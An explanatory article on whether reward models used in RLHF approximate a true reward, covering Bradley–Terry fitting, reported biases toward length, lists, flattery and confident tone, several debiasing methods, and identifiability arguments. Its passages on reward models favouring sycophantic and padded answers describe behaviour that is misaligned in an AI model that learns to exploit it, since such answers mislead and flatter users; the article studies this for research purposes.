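# Is there a true reward that a biased reward model approximates?

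## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of AI chatbots train it on preference data, which records which of two answers a rater chose. The rater may be a person or an AI model standing in for one. The developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

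Researchers often report that reward models are biased, typically because a long answer gets a higher score than a short one that is just as good. Calling this bias assumes that the long answer should have received some other score, the true reward. Most attempts to remove bias treat the observed score as the true reward plus a separate error. Whether a true reward exists is a harder question than the everyday use of "bias" suggests.

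### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the standard example of the method. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote good answers to some prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. Each ranking yielded many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

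To make the reward model, the team then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it until the answer a contractor had ranked higher tended to get the higher number. In the last step, the language model, called the policy in this role, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Without one, training can optimise an imperfect score so heavily that the score rises while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

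Developers have since moved much of this training onto tasks that a program can check without a rater, such as maths problems with known solutions and code with tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference data as one component of current practice, used largely for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The two kinds of reward can also be combined, as in the last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. In the book's chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this one has no obvious right answer. Preference data is therefore used today mostly for questions that have no known right answer to check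 against.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If answers A and B score equally, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A scores 0.6 higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.549), or about 65%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model. When A scores 0.6 higher, the penalty is about 0.44 if the rater chose A and about 1.04 if the rater chose B, in which case training narrows the gap between the scores.

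The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If the two goldfish poems score 1.4 and 0.8, scores of 101.4 and 100.8 would predict the same choices. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this does no harm in training, because reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same best policy under the usual penalty for drift. But a score means nothing on its own, so a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 1. Zero is also a convention (Ouyang's team shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero). By contrast, a leaning towards length varies with the answer and not just with the prompt, so it doesn't cancel out when a long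 answer is compared with a short one.

Rafailov and colleagues, like most writers on the method, also assume that the choices are generated by a latent reward, which nobody can observe directly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, started instead from the choice frequencies and worked out what the fitting recovers when no such reward generates them. Scores can reproduce the frequencies only if the odds of A beating B always equal some number for A divided by some number for B. If raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, no three scores can reproduce those frequencies, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

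Fitting still produces scores, choosing those whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed frequencies. In this case, the three scores are equal if each pair is equally common in the data. A reward model's output is therefore not evidence that a true score exists. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the existence of human preferences first among the assumptions behind the method.

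### The biases that researchers report

People often complain that reward models favor length, formatting, flattery and a confident tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the first three, among other features, by having a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same.

- **Length:** one plain sentence names three benefits; its rival stretches them out with jogging, cycling and cortisol levels.
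- **Formatting:** the rival presents the benefits as a numbered list.
- **Flattery:** the rival tells the user how right they were to ask and calls the question insightful.
- **Confident tone:** "The answer is 12" competes with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12", a contrast from a different set of experiments, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*.

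The effects can be large. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the list won 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1%. Fein and colleagues examined five reward models, and all five tended to score a blunt wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Hedging a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports experiments in which, for a significant share of prompts containing a misconception, answers that agree with it earn more reward on average than answers that correct it.

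The direction of a bias can differ between reward models, though. Fein and colleagues paired correct solutions to school maths problems with wrong ones. Some of the correct solutions were about 170 words long and some were padded to about 480. An older model was far more likely to pick the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, were less likely to pick it when it was padded, so they were now biased against long answers.

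### Biased compared with what?

In those maths tests, padding a correct solution clearly should not make it lose to a wrong one. Fein and colleagues likewise specified how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank hedged answers. It should put a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. They could do this because the questions had known answers, and they acknowledged that many important open-ended tasks are hard to verify. The evidence of bias is therefore clearest on tasks that least need a rater. We have no such ranking for goldfish poems, and people who speak of bias there may mean any of three things.

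People who call a reward model biased may mean that **its preferences don't match raters' choices**. On their rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' preferences differed from the majority choice of three human raters 39.4% of the time. For lists the figure was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too, so by this standard the models' strong preference for lists is barely a bias. In a sample of the training data, raters had picked the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one.

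The 39.4% may partly reflect differences between people, since the raters in the test were not the ones who produced the training data. The distortion shows up mainly on pairs that researchers build to expose it. On ordinary pairs, reward models can match human choices well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose data the models were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors, while the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

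A reward model can also copy every choice faithfully and inherit a mistake, because **raters misstate what they prefer**. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark the errors in answers that language models had written in an assertive or a cautious manner, then checked a subset carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. Someone who wants the truth and picks a falsehood because it sounded sure has misreported their own preference, and the standard is what they would have picked had they spotted the error. (This supposes that the rater had a preference for the choice to misreport, which psychologists dispute.)

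AI raters can also depart from their standard. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The labels record only which answer won, so they don't show which choices departed from the constitution.

Finally, people may call a reward model biased because **what raters prefer is not good**, even when they report it accurately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. Participants read or received AI advice about a personal conflict. Those whose advice simply took the user's side rated it about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. They also became surer that they were in the right, and their willingness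 to apologise or make amends was 28% lower in the experiment with imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts.

Nothing suggests that the raters misjudged how much they liked the advice. The objection is that the advice harmed them or the person they had quarrelled with, and the ratings don't measure harm. If the raters would retract their ratings after seeing these effects, this would be a case of misreported preference after all. But whether they would is a guess that the ratings can't confirm.

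OpenAI's instructions for training data did not match what its researchers cared about most. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when gathering that data, but asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first in the final evaluations. They also wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

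The way to fix a reward model that favours long answers depends on why it favours them. If the raters did not prefer long answers, better-balanced comparisons should correct the model. If they skimmed and mistook length for thoroughness, more comparisons of the same kind will reproduce the mistake, and the raters need more time or a fact-checker. If they enjoy long answers that serve them badly, a developer who shortens the answers is overruling them and needs a reason other than the ratings.

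In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious when, for a given prompt and with the other features held fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it. This definition is precise, but someone must already know what the true reward is to identify any bias with it.

There are three main accounts of what the true reward could be. According to realism, it is a fact about the answer that holds whether or not anyone rates the answer. Constructivists think it is a product of judgement, either a preference the rater forms while rating or the judgement that would result from a suitable procedure. On the aggregation view, it is a summary of many people's differing preferences under a chosen rule.

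## How do debiasing methods split a reward into quality and bias?

To remove a bias from a reward model, researchers have to decide which part of its score to keep. The simplest approach treats the score as a sum, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write as follows:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x))

The additive assumption is that a reward model's score r(x), where x is a prompt together with an answer, is the sum of the true reward r*(x) and a bias term b(c(x)). The feature c(x) is anything measurable about the answer, such as its length in characters. The bias term depends only on that feature, so if the feature is length, a 2,000-character poem gets the same bonus as a 2,000-character tax explanation. The 2024 methods that later researchers built on use some version of this assumption. Many newer methods have no explicit bias term, but they still need a rule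 for telling quality from bias.

Huang and colleagues use r* both for the latent reward behind raters' choices in the Bradley–Terry formula and, in the sum above, for one model's score without the length bonus. If that model also overrates flattery, the second r* still includes that error. So even a perfect correction for length recovers the true reward only if the model has no other faults.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

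Huang and colleagues start with a finished reward model and a large set of answers that it has already scored. They don't retrain the model or collect any new human judgements. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the length and the score of every answer.
2. Estimate the average score of answers at each length.
3. To compare two answers, take the difference between their scores (the margin) and subtract the difference between the averages for their lengths.

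Suppose answer A has 2,000 characters and scores 3.1, while answer B has 800 characters and scores 2.5, so A leads by 0.6. Suppose also that answers of about 2,000 characters score 2.8 on average and answers of about 800 characters score 1.9. Subtracting the 0.9 difference between these averages from A's lead leaves −0.3, so B now wins. The predicted chance that a rater would choose A drops from about 65% to about 43%.

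The calibrated score measures how an answer compares with others of the same length. A's reward is 0.3 above the average for its length, and B's is 0.6 above the average for its own length.

Few answers have exactly 2,000 characters, so the second step has to estimate the average score at that length from answers of similar length. Huang and colleagues use a standard smoothing technique called LOWESS. They prefer it to averaging all the answers within a fixed distance of 2,000 characters, because a narrow window may contain too few answers and a wide one mixes lengths with quite different averages. LOWESS takes the one-third of answers closest to that length and gives the closest ones the most weight. An answer halfway to the edge of this neighbourhood has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has a weight of zero. LOWESS then fits a straight line to the weighted scores and uses the line's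 value at 2,000 characters as the estimate. Three times, it reduces the weight of answers that lie far from the fitted curve and fits again, so that a few outliers don't distort the result. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on a single processor.

An older and cruder fix subtracts a fixed amount for each character. Huang and colleagues set this amount at 0.001 in their comparison, which would take 2.0 from A's score and 0.8 from B's, turning the margin of +0.6 into −0.6. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that barely affects one model's scores can overwhelm another's. A fixed penalty also worsens the bias of newer reward models that already penalize long answers. Local averaging measures each model's own length bias, whether it favors long or short answers. The same procedure works for other features that a program can count, and the team also applied it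 to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in an answer.

### What the subtraction assumes

The method depends above all on an assumption about quality. Take all the pairs in a dataset in which one answer has 2,000 characters and the other has 800. Huang and colleagues assume that the true margin between them averages zero, and that the same holds for any other two lengths. A particular long answer can be much better than a particular short one, but long answers as a group must be neither better nor worse. The additive equation shows why they need this:

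average score at 2,000 − average score at 800 = (average r* at 2,000 − average r* at 800) + (b(2,000) − b(800))

The method can measure only the left-hand side, which is 0.9 in the example. The assumption sets the first bracket on the right to zero, so the method counts all 0.9 as bias. If long answers are better on average, for instance because they leave less out, the method removes that advantage along with the bias.

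Huang and colleagues make two further, less troubling assumptions. The first is that the dataset contains enough answers around every length. In their smallest experiment, with 5,970 answers, some lengths were rare, so they widened the LOWESS neighbourhood from a third of the data to nine tenths. The second is that the bias changes gradually with length, so that answers of 2,000 and 2,010 characters get nearly the same bonus. Anyone with the scored answers can check these assumptions by counting the answers at each length and looking for sudden jumps in the curve. But nobody can tell from the scores alone whether long and short answers are equally good, because r* never appears in them separately from the bias.

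The paper acknowledges that the assumption about quality can fail for some sets of prompts. If every prompt ended with a request to be as concise as possible, length would matter to the true reward. The assumption also fails on RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models have to pick the better of two answers, because picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. To handle such cases, the method multiplies the amount subtracted by a constant, γ, which users can adjust if they know something about how length relates to quality. Answer A loses to B by 0.3 when γ is 1 but wins by 0.15 when γ is 0.5, with the order flipping at two thirds. The choice between A and B therefore depends on γ, which has to be set using information other than the scores.

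The averages also combine answers to different prompts, even though scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The model may happen to score every answer to an essay prompt high. Essay prompts also attract long answers, so those high scores would appear in the curve as an effect of length. Fein and colleagues raise the related objection that a correction may remove the link with length across a whole pool of prompts but leave it among answers to a single prompt. Developers use a reward model to choose between answers to the same prompt, so the bias could still affect their choice.

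### Setting a length term to zero

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) addressed the same problem in a chatbot leaderboard a few months before Huang's team published its method. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions and uses a language model as a judge to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline chatbot. The judge outputs the probability that it prefers the new chatbot's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Because the judge favors long answers, developers could raise a chatbot's win rate just by telling it to be wordy.

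Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they modelled the judge's preference with a logistic regression, which uses the same sigmoid function as Bradley–Terry:

P(judge prefers the chatbot) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by a measure of how much longer the chatbot's answer is. This measure flattens out because extra length is assumed to make less and less difference. It is 0.76 when the answer is longer by one standard deviation of the length differences, and only 0.96 when it is longer by two. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to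 zero and calculate the win rate from the other two terms.

A chatbot might be no better than the baseline but give answers that are all one standard deviation longer. If the coefficient is 0.8, the length term is about 0.61 and the chatbot wins about 65% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 50%.

Dubois and colleagues borrow their reasoning from causal inference. They regard a chatbot's identity as affecting the judge directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and they want to keep only the direct effect. They still assume that the effects are additive, but in the quantity inside the sigmoid rather than in a reward model's score.

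When poor answers also tend to be short, the regression has to attribute their poor results to either quality or length. Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could exploit this by cutting answers short wherever the chatbot does badly. The regression would then attribute the poor results to length, and the correction would discount them. They therefore added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the model term explains as much as it can and length explains what remains. Huang's procedure does the opposite and counts everything that varies with length as bias. The data don't determine either choice. Huang and colleagues point out that the regression also requires information about which chatbot wrote each answer and to which instruction, so it suits a leaderboard better than a reward model that has to score new answers from any source.

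### Training the reward model to keep them apart

A developer can build the sum of quality and bias into the reward model instead of correcting scores afterwards. A reward model's head is the layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave their reward model two heads, one for quality and one for length, and trained the sum of their outputs to predict raters' choices. They then used only the quality head to train a chatbot.

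Raters' choices constrain only the sum of the two heads' scores. The model would make the same prediction if a margin of +0.6 consisted of −0.3 for quality and +0.9 for length, or of +0.2 and +0.4. Chen and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training. One encourages the length head's score to correlate with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and discourages the quality head's score from doing so. The other pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular, so that the heads draw on different aspects of the representation. A quality head whose weights were all zero would satisfy both penalties but measure nothing, so the team also normalised the weights.

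This design measures length by token count but has no direct measure of quality. Quality is whatever helps predict the choices without correlating with length. The paper acknowledges that all but one of the parts need direct supervision, because a model can't learn to separate them without a constraint of this kind.

The correlation that Chen and colleagues penalise measures only a linear relation between length and reward, but the real relation may be curved. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model and deliberately let it pick up the length bias. They then train a small neural network to predict the model's scores from length alone, which lets them fit a curve of any shape. Next, they resume training the reward model to predict raters' choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the curve.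 Because the bias changes as the reward model changes, they alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time.

The curves they found rise steeply for short answers and flatten for longer ones, and some dip slightly at the end. A fixed penalty per character that suited short answers would therefore be too large for long ones. Zhao and colleagues list Huang's method among those that assume a straight line, which seems a little unfair, since lines fitted separately around each length can follow a curve. More importantly, Huang's team only subtracts from finished scores, whereas retraining lets the reward model learn other ways to predict what raters chose.

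*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter definition of being free of a bias. A reward model is *counterfactually invariant* to length if an answer's score would have been the same had that answer been longer or shorter. Nobody can observe this directly, because the dataset doesn't record what a 100-word answer would have looked like at 50 words. Wang and colleagues instead sort answers into bins by length and penalise the reward model whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins. This is more demanding than equalising the averages, because the spread of the scores has to match too.

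A reward model could pass that test without being invariant. It might favour jargon in long answers and plain words in short ones, with the same spread of scores in each bin, and then lengthening a particular answer could change its score. The authors accept that their condition is necessary but not sufficient. They also tried a milder version that compares the bins separately among the answers raters chose and among those they rejected. This version doesn't require long and short answers to be equally good, because long answers may score higher overall if raters chose them more often. In a footnote, the authors define "true" as what the user believes to be true, which is a more modest claim than their causal vocabulary might suggest.

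### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Several methods from 2026 skip the relation between length and score and change the reward model's internal workings instead. As a reward model reads an answer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The head computes the score from the last of these lists. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to padding. They take the correct solutions from their maths tests, each in a concise and a padded version, average the activations for the padded ones, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. Calling this direction p and the activations for a new answer h, they compute

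h_new = h − (p · h) p

and give h_new to the unchanged head. The number p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and the formula sets it to zero.

If the head is linear, as it usually is, this again amounts to subtracting a bias term from the score. The term equals p · h multiplied by the amount the head adds to the score per unit of the feature. Suppose that amount is 0.3, answer A measures 3 units and answer B measures half a unit. A then loses 0.9 and B loses 0.15, so B narrowly wins, 2.35 to 2.2. But the character count no longer determines the bias term. Two answers of 2,000 characters can lose different amounts if the reward model represents one as padded and the other as dense.

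The choice of examples also changes what counts as bias. Both solutions in each pair are correct, so the direction reflects padding at a fixed level of correctness. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference between equally correct answers. They say explicitly that they aren't trying to make rewards unrelated to length overall, so long answers may still score higher on average if they are more often right. Their method therefore avoids Huang's assumption that long and short answers are equally good, but it assumes that a single direction can capture padding and that padding in a maths solution looks much like padding elsewhere. They were cautious about the second assumption, and built a new direction from answers to open-ended prompts when choosing among answers of that kind.

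The same method works for hedging but not for sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreeing with the user, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other harm.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a different part of the network. They look for individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median over a sample of 500 benchmark examples. They want to know what the rewards would be if the answers were alike in these features, which is almost the question Dubois and colleagues asked about the leaderboard.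 They chose how many neurons to replace by checking accuracy on the same sample, and used medians rather than zeros because medians did best on benchmarks, so in practice the benchmark's labels determine how much of the score they treat as style.

To remove a reward model's formatting bias, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *SteerRM* generate 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with headings, bullets and bold type and the other in plain text. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses the model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting and set them to zero whenever the model scores an answer. Because the wording in each pair is identical, the method needs no assumption about the average quality of formatted answers. It does assume that formatting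 itself adds no quality, although it might help a reader follow a long set of instructions.

All these researchers decide in advance which features to correct, and apply the same correction everywhere. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead prepares a separate edit to the head for each of several named features, then chooses which edits to apply to each dataset. Each edit is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the program selects the features that are most closely tied to the scores and whose edits would change the scores most. This selection needs no preference labels, which makes the method easy to apply, but a strong link between length and reward triggers a correction even on a dataset where the longer answers are better.

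### Changing the training examples

Another method leaves the score alone and changes the comparisons from which the model learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used rewritten answers to expose the biases towards lists and wordiness, also used rewriting as a remedy. They look for training pairs in which neither answer shows a given feature, such as jargon. A language model then adds jargon to the rejected answer, and the original chosen answer is still marked as better in the new training pair. After enough of these pairs, jargon no longer predicts which answer is preferred.

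A language model that rewrites an answer to add jargon may also smooth the grammar or change the tone. To measure a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the answer a second time to remove the added feature, and compare the two rewritten versions. Since both have been rewritten, the feature is the main difference between them. The training pairs have a different weakness, which is that the added feature always appears in the losing answer. A reward model can therefore learn to penalize jargon when it should ignore it. The team mixes in ordinary comparisons from a public chatbot site, mainly to keep the training data from drifting too far from normal answers.

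A researcher who lists biases may also miss some, and correcting one can make another worse. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) specify quality instead of listing biases. They have a language model name the attributes of a good answer to a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and they assume that the true reward depends only on the question and those attributes. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

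To teach the reward model to ignore everything outside a language model's list of good attributes, one method attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked about a mortgage, however much they differ in length or layout. This works without anyone naming length or layout as a bias, but it means that the list alone defines quality. If the language model leaves humour off the list for a comic poem, humour doesn't count as part of the poem's quality, however much readers enjoy it. The method also relies on the assumption that the link between the listed attributes and the true reward would stay the same if different people did the labelling, which is doubtful where tastes differ.

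*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another, without a fixed list of features. It tests each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first score rises and the second falls, the behaviour probably influences the reward model. The method then picks out the influences that seem unrelated to the substance of an answer and builds training pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The tests can show which behaviours change the score, but deciding which of those are biases requires a separate judgement about quality.

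*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that changes how much each training pair counts, without changing the raters' choices, rewriting answers or adding a bias term. It relies on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better and worse answers in different styles. The better answer has the more polished style on the easy part of the benchmark, and the worse answer does on the hard part, so a reward model that goes by style does well on the easy part and badly on the hard part. The researchers aim for slightly worse results on the easy part and better results on the hard part. They estimate how each training pair influences these results, calculate a new weight for each pair, and train the reward model again. The benchmark's makers had to decide which answer was better regardless of style, so the method's definition of bias depends on their decisions.

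## Can preference data tell quality apart from bias?

The additive assumption splits a reward model's score into a true reward and a bias term, but the scores fit every possible version of this split. Take any function b of an answer's length c(x), and it is always true that

r(x) = [r(x) − b(c(x))] + b(c(x))

The bracket can serve as the true reward and the last term as the bias whether b gives long answers a large bonus, penalises them, or is zero everywhere, in which case the reward model has no length bias. The true reward is therefore not identifiable from the scores, because many candidates remain even with unlimited data and the additive assumption.

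### One dataset, several winners

In the earlier example, answer A (2,000 characters) led answer B (800 characters) by 0.6, but B won by 0.3 once the correction by Huang and colleagues had removed the whole 0.9 difference between the averages for their lengths. Suppose instead that useful content in longer answers accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9. The bias is then only 0.4, the corrected margin is +0.2, and A wins. The scores are the same in every row of this table:

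| Part of the 0.9 due to quality | Part due to bias | Corrected margin of A over B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1.3 | −0.4 | +1.0 | 73% |

In the last row, the reward model undervalues long answers, even though it gives them higher scores on average.

Huang and colleagues get the top row only because of their assumption about average quality. Setting their constant γ to 0.44 instead of 1 gives the second row. Scoring another million answers would measure the 0.9 more precisely but would not show how to divide it.

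Raters' choices can't separate quality from bias if the raters themselves add a length bonus to the quality they perceive, because their choices then depend only on the total. Similarly, the reward model in *ODIN* predicts preferences from the sum of its two heads, one for quality and one for length.

If the additive assumption holds, though, the scores do determine the true margin between any two answers of equal length. Both answers get the same bonus, so it cancels when we compare them. For example, if another answer of 2,000 characters scores 2.7, A beats it by 0.4 in every row of the table. The only thing the scores don't determine is how quality changes with length on average.

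In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) count ambiguity in a reward as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The constant that comparisons leave open for each prompt meets this criterion. The length curve doesn't, because a developer who adopts the top row will train a chatbot to write answers like B, while one who adopts the second row will train it to write answers like A.

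### Which term gets the credit?

The regression that corrects the AlpacaEval leaderboard for length faces a similar problem, because a chatbot's general ability and the length of its answers can explain the same results. To test how far a developer could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the correction raised to 25.9% without a penalty on the length coefficient and to 12.2% with one.

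The answers and the judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases. We know that 25.9% is far too high only because we know that somebody mutilated the answers, and the regression's data don't include that fact. A heavier penalty would move the figure back towards 3.7%, but it would also leave more of the judge's ordinary length bias uncorrected. Dubois and colleagues chose a penalty weak enough to make no noticeable difference to chatbots whose answers had not been tampered with.

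Even when nobody is gaming the evaluation, it can also be unclear whether longer answers win because of quality or bias. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline chatbot, a version of GPT-4, to be as concise as it could without leaving out anything necessary. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers fell from 50% to 22.9%, and the regression that corrects for length raised it to 41.9%. The remaining shortfall of 8.1 points could be length bias that the regression failed to remove, or useful content that the concise answers lacked despite the instruction.

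### When no answers have the right length

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, raise a different objection to the regression. Some chatbots may never write answers as short as the baseline's, which would leave no data on how well they would do at that length. This would violate the condition known in causal inference as positivity, or overlap.

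If a chatbot's answers are all between one and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the regression's measure of extra length ranges only from 0.76 to just under 1. If the chatbot is no better than the baseline and the length coefficient is 0.8, it should win between 65% and 69% of the time, depending on the answer's length. If it has a quality advantage of 0.7 and length makes no difference, it should win 67% of the time. These predictions are so close that the results can hardly distinguish between them. Yet the length-controlled win rate is 50% if length explains the wins and 67% if quality does, and the penalty on the length coefficient pushes the estimate towards 67%.

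D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected this problem in one of their own experiments. They trained a small Llama model to imitate a stronger model, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, but its best gains on two versions of a test of questions with known answers were 2.45 and 5.05 points. The model that did best on this test gained 7.65 and 5.95 points there, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 5.08 points. A lack of overlap in answer lengths may explain this, but they did not check how often the imitator's answers were as short as the baseline's.

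They suggest asking such a chatbot for shorter answers when its normal ones are all too long. Better data can therefore solve the problem of missing overlap, but not the problem of how to divide the 0.9. Some features rarely vary independently, however. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. If two features always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data.

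### Any reward fits any behaviour

The one-line argument about scores is a special case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an AI that tries to work out what a person wants by watching them act. People often act against their own interests, so the AI has to infer both a reward function and what they call a planner. The reward function gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function explain the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

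Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives. They assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it can't learn more by watching for longer. The AI also has no safe course of action. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

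The natural reply is that most of these explanations are absurd, and that the AI should prefer the simplest one. But some absurd explanations are also very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three, which look like this for a rater who always chooses the longer answer:

- **The rater wants nothing.** Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner picks the longer answer regardless.
- **The rater wants exactly what they choose.** Each choice the rater actually makes has a reward of 1 and every alternative has 0. The planner takes the highest reward on offer, so the rater never makes a mistake.
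- **The rater wants the opposite of what they choose.** Each actual choice has a reward of −1 and every alternative has 0. The planner takes the lowest reward on offer, so every choice is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations is the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

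A sensible explanation would probably be longer, since it would have to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but call it a conjecture. Their evidence is that people disagree, and sometimes change their minds, about which behaviour is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

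Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If we take a sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs back before it acts, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a rater likes accurate answers or hates them and is very bad at avoiding them. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because anyone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program. Considering the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

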